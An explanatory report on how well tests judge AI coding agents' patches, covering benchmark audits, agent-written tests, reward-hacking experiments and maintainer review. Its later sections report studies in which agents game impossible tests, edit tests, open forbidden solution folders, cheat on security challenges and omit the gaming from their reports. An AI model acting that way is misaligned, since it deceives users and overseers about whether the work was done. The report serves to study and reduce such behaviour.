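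The first stage of SWE-ABS looks for code that the tests never run. A language model receives the issue, the human patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. Given a second prompt, the model looks for assertions that only the human patch could satisfy and loosens them. SWE-ABS then uses program slicing to find the lines in the same function or class that can affect the edited lines or be affected by them. If the tests miss some of those lines, the model writes tests that reach them.

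Tests often miss a fault even when they run the faulty line, as one of the Django tasks shows. Django has a command that opens a PostgreSQL database from the terminal. The issue asked for the command to put the password in an environment variable and start the database program with a Python function called subprocess.run. That function accepts only text in environment variables, so the human patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the original test used the password "secret", which is already text. The test ran the faulty line in each of them, so a coverage report would have shown nothing missing. The fault appears only when the password is something other than text, such as a number.

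The second stage looks for such gaps by introducing faults. A model writes mutants, altered versions of the human patch that still pass the original tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. A majority vote of three language-model judgements then determines whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the human patch. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests, the model writes a new test that the mutant fails, and if a harmless mutant fails a test, the model loosens that test.

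To resolve one issue in the astronomy library astropy, for example, a file reader had to accept commands and the missing-data marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepted only "NO" and "no", but it passed because no test included "No".

Yu, Cao and colleagues measured what each part contributed. The first batch of model-written tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding the search for unreached lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6. The small gain from coverage fits Goodenough and Gerhart's argument that running every line is a weak standard. Two team members classified 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

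SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark covering four programming languages, has longer tasks that are harder for agents to solve, but its tests were no better at catching wrong solutions. On a sample of 150 tasks, strengthening the tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### Right patches that failed

False rejection is harder to audit. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. But a patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be right and the test too strict, and someone has to compare the patch with an informal issue description to tell which.

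In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit in which engineers reviewed 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any task they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint example, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never requested, as in the sympy example. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. OpenAI picked the tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% rate cannot be extended to the rest of the benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of Verified.

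GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, even though an agent should rarely pass tests that require something the issue doesn't mention. The tests for one task required a new parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning referred to Django introducing a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Code and release notes from open-source projects like Django are common training material. Every model that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Besides lowering scores, overly strict tests therefore favour models that have memorised the human fix. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

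That recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, using an automated filter to pick out 286 for closer review. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate excludes any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not pick out.

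"Broken" covers tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements or were misleading, and tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so for only 4.1%.

The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of them. The model presumably earned the rest by guessing or remembering details that the description left out, although OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised solutions in Pro than in Verified.

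### Loosening the tests

Expert review is expensive to repeat for every benchmark, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate it. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the issue, but have seen neither the tests nor the human fix. The models then judged, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the tests. A task counted as over-specified if both models gave it 3 or more. A 3 means that the tests allow only one of several acceptable behaviours, such as the exact wording of an error message. A 4 means that they check how the programmer wrote the fix.

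In one Django issue, a date picker crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The hidden test requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the date picker already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

On 206 tasks whose status was known from earlier human reviews and agents' results, the two models together flagged 89% of the over-specified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false alarms there. On average, the 30 best entries on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

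That gap doesn't prove that the failing patches were right, since flagged tasks might simply be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu ran the audit in the opposite direction from SWE-ABS. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen whatever the issue had left open in the tests of the flagged tasks, without seeing any agent's patch. A loosened set of tests counted as valid only under three conditions:

1. The original, unrepaired code still failed at least one of the tests for the issue.
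2. The human patch passed.
3. Agent patches that had passed before still passed.

They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the issue but broken nothing else. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. Counting all of those as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's total, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

### How far to trust the new verdicts

A weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was too strict. To see how much of the 61% came from this, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and forced Claude to loosen their tests anyway. Of 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) now passed, most of them from just five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of those patches and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches handled the reported case but missed a closely related one that the original test had rightly covered.

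When Claude was allowed to refuse, it left the tests of all 79 tasks unchanged, which suggests that it can distinguish an over-specified test from a fair one. But Claude was also one of the two models that had flagged the tasks, so this result partly repeats its earlier judgment. The three conditions also don't prevent tests from being loosened too much. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, even an incorrect one such as /tmp/pylint. Aggarwal and Hu therefore describe the gain in scores as an upper limit.

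Stricter tests can also misjudge patches, because auditors usually take the human patch as the standard. The 51 undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample behave differently from the human patch, but nobody could show that the difference was a mistake. Many agents' patches did something extra, such as handling an unusual input that the human developer had ignored. Such additions can make a program more robust, but they can also be unwanted.

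Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose tests still required details of the human patch, despite steps meant to prevent this. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The human fix happened to cut the display off at 42 characters, and a new test rejected any fix that showed more. The team corrected these tests before calculating the headline result. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% instead of 20%.

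Even the password example is debatable. The issue, as Aggarwal and Hu present it, asks for a change in how the command passes the password and doesn't mention passwords that are not text. A patch without the conversion will crash if someone configures a numeric password. Whether that is a bug in the patch or a mistake in the configuration depends on what Django promises its users. A careful developer might well add the conversion, but Aggarwal and Hu's standard is whether every reasonable fix would include it, and that is less clear.

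Subject to these doubts, the two kinds of audit give rough estimates of the quantities in the formula for what a pass is worth. Thirty entries with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed the original tests and 3,959 failed. Suppose first that all 2,184 passing attempts that SWE-ABS rejected were wrong, and that every failing attempt was wrong too. The original tests then accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, so *f*, the share of wrong attempts accepted, is about 36%. If 1,331 of the failing attempts were in fact correct, the most that the loosened tests would support, *f* rises to about 45% and *s*, the share of correct attempts accepted, falls from 100% to about 87%.

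| | All failures were wrong | 1,331 failures were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 8,857 | 10,188 |
| Share accepted (*s*) | 100% | 87% |
| Wrong attempts | 6,143 | 4,812 |
| Share accepted (*f*) | 36% | 45% |
| A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The two studies may not have used exactly the same 30 entries, and *f* would be higher if SWE-ABS also missed some wrong patches. But on either assumption, a pass is modest evidence that a patch is correct. About 80% of these passing patches were correct, mainly because more than half of all the agents' attempts, passing or failing, were correct.

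The two errors don't cancel out, even though one raises scores and the other lowers them, because they affect different tasks and agents. Each correction changed the order of nearly the whole leaderboard. When two agents are a few points apart, the change in order matters more than the average size of the error.

### Adding security tests

Ordinary tests omit some requirements, mainly security, because nobody reporting a bug thinks to mention them. For example, a web application can do everything its users ask and still let a stranger read its database.

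Recent benchmarks therefore include attacks on the finished program as well as tests of its features. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that the same program has to pass both kinds of test, because functional tests miss vulnerabilities and a program can pass the security tests if the requested feature, and with it anything to attack, has been removed. The study cites earlier work in which several apparent security improvements disappeared once researchers also checked that the code still worked.

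BaxBench applies this approach to web applications. It runs functional tests and then tries a set of exploits, and it counts a program as correct and secure only if the program passes the tests and every exploit fails. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used it to compare three ways of producing the code, first without any reminder about security. At least one exploit succeeded against about a third of the programs: 9 of 23 when the researchers called the model directly, 7 of 22 when an agent built the application with the FastAPI framework, and 6 of 23 when it used Flask. These figures only approximate the share of working code that is insecure, because they include every program on which all the security tests ran to completion, whether or not it passed the functional tests.

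When the prompt listed security requirements written to match the exploits, the combined number of programs open to those exploits fell from 22 of 68 to 9 of 59, or about one in seven. The samples are small, but they suggest that the models could avoid many of the flaws and did so only when asked.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) extends the method to 450 tasks in seven programming languages, with agents working on realistic projects. Its developers run each task's tests on a reference solution and on an empty one, which guards against tests that a program could pass by doing nothing.

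A successful exploit is also stronger evidence than most of what the other audits produce. It demonstrates a fault without comparing the program to a human patch, so it is much harder to argue that the program is different but correct. A failed exploit is weaker evidence because it rules out only that one attack.

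## Experiments on agents that write their own tests or are rewarded for passing them

In those audits, people wrote the official tests, and the agents never saw them. Most everyday programming has no hidden tests. The agent writes some tests itself, runs them along with any the project already has, and reports that the task is done. If it has misunderstood the task, its code and tests can share the same mistake. A different problem arises when the agent can see the tests and is told to pass them or rewarded in training for passing them, because it may be able to pass without doing the task.

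### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well agents perform when nobody else checks their work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code from its earlier answers. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the result and gets the next request whether or not it passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests.

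On average, the ten models completed 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time on sound code, but only 51% of the chains. Part of that drop occurs because a chain gives an agent more chances to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance on each of 20 requests would get all of them right about 36% of the time, and 39% of the actual attempts had no miss or broken test at any step. The 51% is higher because it is based only on the final code, after the agent had repaired some earlier mistakes. But the models also did worse on individual requests within the chains, with success rates between 66% and 84% depending on the model.

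Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on different versions of the code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' own code. Who had written the code made little difference, since the success rate on agent-written code that had passed every hidden test was on average only one percentage point lower than on human code. Most mistakes remained, as agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

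The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. For all but one model, the most common fault was breaking something the request had not mentioned, which a test of the new feature is unlikely to catch.

A second agent reviewing the work would not have helped much. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and approval from either kind of reviewer hardly changes the odds that the code is right.

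After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repairs. This outside information did raise the share of completed chains, from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Restarting the agent without the message did not help. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. When two models were wrongly told that correct work had failed, about 98% of their repairs left the code still passing.

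However, that message came from a grader that had the hidden tests, and a person trying out the program would miss some of the faults. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no person had yet reviewed the wording, so the tests may have rejected some correct code. This matters less for the comparison between sound and faulty code, because both sides used the same requests and tests.

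### Judging patches with tests that agents wrote

Researchers often grade an agent's test by checking whether it fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, call this check easy to exploit because it ignores what the test asserts and which cases it covers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, therefore ran each agent's tests on many patches for the same issue. They first removed tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too closely tied to one implementation, along with tasks that most agents found easy. They then collected 82,579 patches for the remaining 619 tasks, about a third of them correct according to the official tests.

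The table shows four of the twelve systems compared. The last column is the ratio *s*/*f* from the formula for the value of a pass, calculated from the previous two columns. The ratio is a minimum because some test runs gave no usable verdict, and those count as neither acceptance nor rejection.

| Model writing the tests | Recognised the reference patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by at least |
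|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 2.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Passing Claude Opus 5's tests was slightly stronger evidence that a patch was correct than passing GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Opus 5's tests accepted more wrong patches.

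These ratios can't be compared with the 1.9 to 2.8 estimated earlier for SWE-bench's official tests, even though they look better. Every wrong patch in this collection had already failed the official tests, so the collection leaves out the subtle faults those tests miss.

Lu and colleagues also counted the tasks on which an agent's tests accepted the reference patch and classified every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, at 9.2% of tasks. The standard is strict, because a single error among an average of 133 patches fails the task.

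One of the tasks came from Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default_bind setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. The test also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the issue didn't mention, so it wrongly rejected a patch that the official tests accept. It accepted another patch that the official tests reject, because it didn't check the order of the addresses as they do. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because the issue didn't mention order either, and a patch that lists the addresses in another order may do everything the issue asked.

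Training seems to improve a model's ability to write tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The training roughly tripled the share of tasks on which all the model's verdicts were right, and it also made the model better at fixing bugs.

### Whether a test would notice the code breaking

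A test can run code without checking the result. Suppose a function subtracts a discount from a price, and a test calls it with a price of 100 and does nothing else. A coverage report will show that the test ran every line, but the test will still pass if someone changes the function to add the discount.

Mutation testing, which SWE-ABS used to find such gaps, can also grade a set of tests. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. A perfect score may be impossible because some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can detect them.

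Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used a simple form of mutation testing on 90 tasks in which an agent had to write tests for existing code. Grading has three parts:

1. The agent submits a list of its tests, and a language model checks that the list describes them accurately.
2. The grading program runs the tests twice, first on the working code and then with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second.
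3. A language model applies a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that experts wrote for the task. The required criteria concern which behaviours the tests cover.

Replacing the code with a stub is the crudest mutation. Tests that fail this check would not detect that the feature was missing, and even those that pass might not catch a smaller error, such as a swapped plus and minus. GPT-5.4 scored highest, passing all three parts on 44% of the tasks. Every model passed the second part more often than the third, usually by 10 to 15 points, and even the best models missed unusual cases. So agents often wrote tests that would catch a missing feature but not all the ways the feature could go wrong.

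### Asking agents to use better techniques

Metamorphic testing and similar techniques can check a program when nobody has written down the right answers. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the software engineer Luu tested whether agents told to use these techniques do better on a task involving Zstd, a widely used data compression format. Agents received the written standard with its corrections, had no internet access and did not see the tests, according to Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, which used the same task.

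GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the program in Rust under 30 conditions. Twenty-five added an instruction such as "Use test-driven development", four supplied a longer set of written instructions called a skill, and one added nothing. Luu ran each condition 160 times, half at medium effort and half at very high effort, and compared the shares of runs that passed all the hidden tests.

No approach did much better than the rest, and agents with no extra instruction scored well above average. Luu read through the agents' work and found that they had mostly written ordinary unit tests and used the technique named in their instructions superficially or not at all.

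| Technique | What it checks | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | A rule that should hold for every input, such as "compressing and then decompressing returns the original", on inputs that a program generates | Checked simple rules. With one library, 63 of 160 runs checked a single rule |
| Differential testing | Whether two programs give the same output for the same input | Never built two complete programs, and repeated the same mistakes in both versions |
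| Metamorphic testing | Whether related inputs give outputs that are related as expected | Chose some sensible relations, but for parts of the program that seldom went wrong |
| Fuzzing | Often only whether the program crashes, on a flood of randomised inputs | Mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid |
| Mutation testing | Whether the tests notice planted faults | Rarely did it |

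The differential tests failed in the way Weyuker had warned that pseudo-oracles could. Fuzzing did better when the agent generated random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data. The agent did this in 10 of the 160 runs, and half of those runs found real bugs.

In test-driven development, the programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Agents told to do this wrote twice as many tests as agents with no instruction, but the tests were no better and their programs were correct less often. One Zstd feature splits data into four streams, and these agents often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass. Other agents tested whether their program handled bits in the right order with a sequence that reads the same in both directions, so a program that reversed the order would also pass.

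Agents can avoid this mistake by choosing inputs on which a correct program and a plausible wrong one give different results. Luu wrote a short skill based on this idea, telling agents to list likely errors and misreadings before starting and to find a check that would expose each one. It got the highest score of all. Luu is cautious about this result because agents ignored much of the skill, and some still tested bit order with symmetrical input. Luu's joke instruction, "Make no mistakes", also scored slightly higher than no instruction, which suggests that much of the ranking is chance.

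The experiment covered one model and mainly one program, though Luu saw similar behaviour in 40 runs per condition on a standard for email. It shows what happens when someone names a technique and gives the agent no further guidance. In Luu's experience, agents often write good tests after someone looks at their first attempt and adds a few more sentences of guidance.

### Why rewarding a pass raises false acceptance

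The agents discussed so far had no incentive to favour weak tests, but rewarding an agent for passing creates one. Satisfying the tests without doing the task is called test gaming. It can arise without any intention to deceive, because training favours any behaviour that passes the tests.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts at some task are correct, 69% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% game the tests. The tests accept all the correct attempts, all the gaming and 10% of the ordinary mistakes. A lab keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model until it produces the three kinds in the same proportions as they appear among those passes. Then it repeats the process. (Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it pushes in the same direction.)

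| | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Gaming | Share of wrong attempts accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 11% |
| After one round | 79% | 18% | 2.6% | 21% |
| After two rounds | 95% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 63% |
| After three rounds | 97% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 94% |

After training, nearly all the model's attempts are correct. But training removed the mistakes that the tests could catch and kept the ones they could not, so the tests now accept almost all of the remaining wrong attempts. Before training they accepted only 11% of wrong attempts, and anyone still using that figure would trust the tests far too much. Choosing a passing attempt from a large sample has the same effect as one round of training, without changing the model.

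The ratio of gaming to correct attempts stays at 1 to 30 because the tests accept both every time. If only 0.1% of first attempts at a hard task are correct and 1% game the tests, the model ends up gaming ten times for every correct answer. If the tests are so strict that no honest solution can pass, only gaming earns a reward. Overly strict tests therefore do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they only lower the score.

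Some evidence supports this account. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, cite earlier research in which gaming increased as training optimized harder for an imperfect measure. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after removing any trace of the known fixes. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer at some point, mainly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer was accessible. That is plausible, but Gui could observe only the finished models, not how the companies had trained them.

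Developers can watch for reward hacking by using two graders. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a lenient grader supplies the training reward, and a stricter one checks the same programs without affecting the reward. If the lenient grader's pass rate rises faster than the strict one's, the model is learning to exploit the difference between them.

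### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is usually hard to prove that an agent passed a particular test by gaming it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. For example, a task may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, so any program that passes must have broken the specification.

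The experiment used 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Each task has one version in which a single expected answer is wrong and another in which two tests require different answers for the same input. The agents could see and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

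On the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5's rate was 54% when the tests contradicted each other, and 2.9% on the short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong answer. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the rates on the SWE-bench tasks fell close to zero, which confirms that the agents had passed because they had seen the tests, not through a lucky mistake.

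An agent might reasonably think that a test is more up to date than the description, and in ordinary work it would sometimes be right. But these agents had clear instructions to stop when the two conflicted, so that excuse is weak here. It is stronger in later experiments with vaguer instructions.

### How often newer models game tests

In 2026 several groups repeated the experiment on newer models. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 short tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. They told the agents to follow the description, but also that code passing all the tests would be accepted. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four models on ImpossibleBench for comparison with its own benchmark. Anthropic also tests its models on impossible coding problems, and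 the web page *Reward Hacking* summarises the results.

| Measured by | Share of impossible tasks on which the model passed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, as summarised in *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 45%, Claude Mythos Preview 37.5% |
| Roth and colleagues, August 2026 | 78% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 |
| Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 0% |
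| Ghosh, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 21.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 2.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 1.7% |

The newest Claude models had much lower rates than most of the others, but a model's rate can vary between experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gamed a test in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but it did so on 43% of Ghosh's tasks with one wrong answer. The 21.7% figure also includes tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and the model passed none of those. The two experiments used different tasks and instructions, and Ghosh's set-up allowed agents to change the tests. A company that wants to know how often its own agents game tests will have to measure this under its own working conditions.

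Agents also have no honest way to pass impossible tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents game tests when they could do the work. Two other experiments come closer to measuring this. Roth and colleagues took 89 ordinary tasks and left the solution and the tests in a folder with a note saying not to explore it. Without any further warning, the five models opened those files on 23% to 48% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for gaming, four of these models did so at most 2% of the time. *Every Model Cheats*, a July 2026 study of computer-security challenges, reports that 78 of 210 passes (37%) involved cheating. Counting only clean solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The security challenges had no unit tests, but gaming unit tests inflates a benchmark's scores in the same way.

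Results on how difficulty affects gaming seem to conflict. Roth and colleagues, like Gui, found more gaming on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both may be right, because difficulty makes a shortcut more attractive when a task can be done honestly, but when every task is impossible, an easier one may be easier to game.

### What reduces test gaming

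Clear instructions can greatly reduce gaming of tests. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose instruction to pass the tests with a strict one to stop if a test was wrong. With the same change, o3's rate was still 33%, and on the longer SWE-bench tasks a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, which eliminated gaming in all 280 runs across seven models.

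Some gaming therefore comes from unclear priorities, which a user can easily fix. But when GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek gamed the tests in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, their reasoning showed they had recognised the contradiction 95% of the time, while their reports clearly mentioned it only 27% of the time. A user who read only the report would usually have believed the pass was genuine.

General warnings work less well than specific ones. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a warning not to exploit any weakness in the environment roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 48% to 60%. Forbidding the folder by name lowered the rate to between 0% and 4.5% for the other four models and to 16% for Gemini. People can only forbid the use of a specific weakness if they know about it, so the results for the general warning are probably the better guide to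 practice.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model that its work will be reviewed reduces gaming. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 of 60 tasks. That fell to 8 when a notice told the model that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 when it told the model that a person would review the work, and to 1 when it instead told the model not to fit its code to particular tests. The number of honest passes did not fall. Ozer and Nti tried a similar notice about a human auditor and found no reliable effect.

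Restricting agents' access to the tests also reduces gaming. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated it, but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, since agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and still prevented some of the gaming. This worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had gamed the tasks mostly by editing the tests.

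Letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming from 33% to 38%. Letting them end the task by asking for a person to step in reduced GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

The simplest check may be to ask the agent what it did. Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 passes on impossible tasks, and in every report the agent admitted that it had fitted the code to the faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned this in any of their 52 cases before they were asked.

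## What maintainers and whole assignments demand beyond passing tests

Code is correct if it does what its specification says on every permitted input, and acceptable if a project's maintainers are willing to merge it and look after it. It can be one without the other. Ruggles's flush method worked, but Django's maintainers declined it because they had other plans. Conversely, most of the bugs that SWE-bench asks agents to fix are in code that maintainers once accepted.

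SWE-bench's score is an imperfect measure of correctness and isn't designed to measure whether maintainers would accept the code, so a score of 60% doesn't show that the agent could resolve 60% of real issues.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested that reading in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally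 merged.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and did not tell the maintainers where the patch came from. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. To make allowances for the agents, METR deleted debugging files they had left behind and told the maintainers not to mind if a patch had no new tests.

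The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70% of issues and the maintainers would accept its patches for 34%, the gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which narrows the gap to 20 points.

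Across the five models, the test pass rate exceeded the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches by an average of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that the maintainers would merge their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, then, the maintainers accepted about two in five of the agents' passing patches, compared with about two in three of the human ones.

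METR also expressed the difference in terms of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

### How solid the gap is

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people, and that rate is estimated from only 47 patches. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The baseline may also be too high, because a maintainer could recognise a fix that is already in the project, and the real gap would then be smaller.

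Fussiness over final details can't fully explain the gap. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' success rate was still 23.8 points below their test scores, before any adjustment.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there might reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's.

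There is only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores.

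METR lists further limits. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, so they had no test results or automatic style checks. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard.

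In an earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks from two large projects. These tasks were much bigger than those in the later study, with human fixes averaging more than 500 lines rather than about 17. The agent often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low general quality. METR gave documentation as an example of work that automatic tests can't easily judge. It added that training on automatically scored tasks may make models better at those tasks than at the rest of a developer's job.

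### Reasons for refusing a patch

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches failed at their core function: they did not resolve the issue or had bugs. Some resolved the issue but broke other code. Others had poor code quality; for example, they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two problems make a patch incorrect in the narrow sense, since a verbose patch may still do exactly what the issue asks.

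Many of the rejections were for functional errors, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 showed little increase in accepted patches, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

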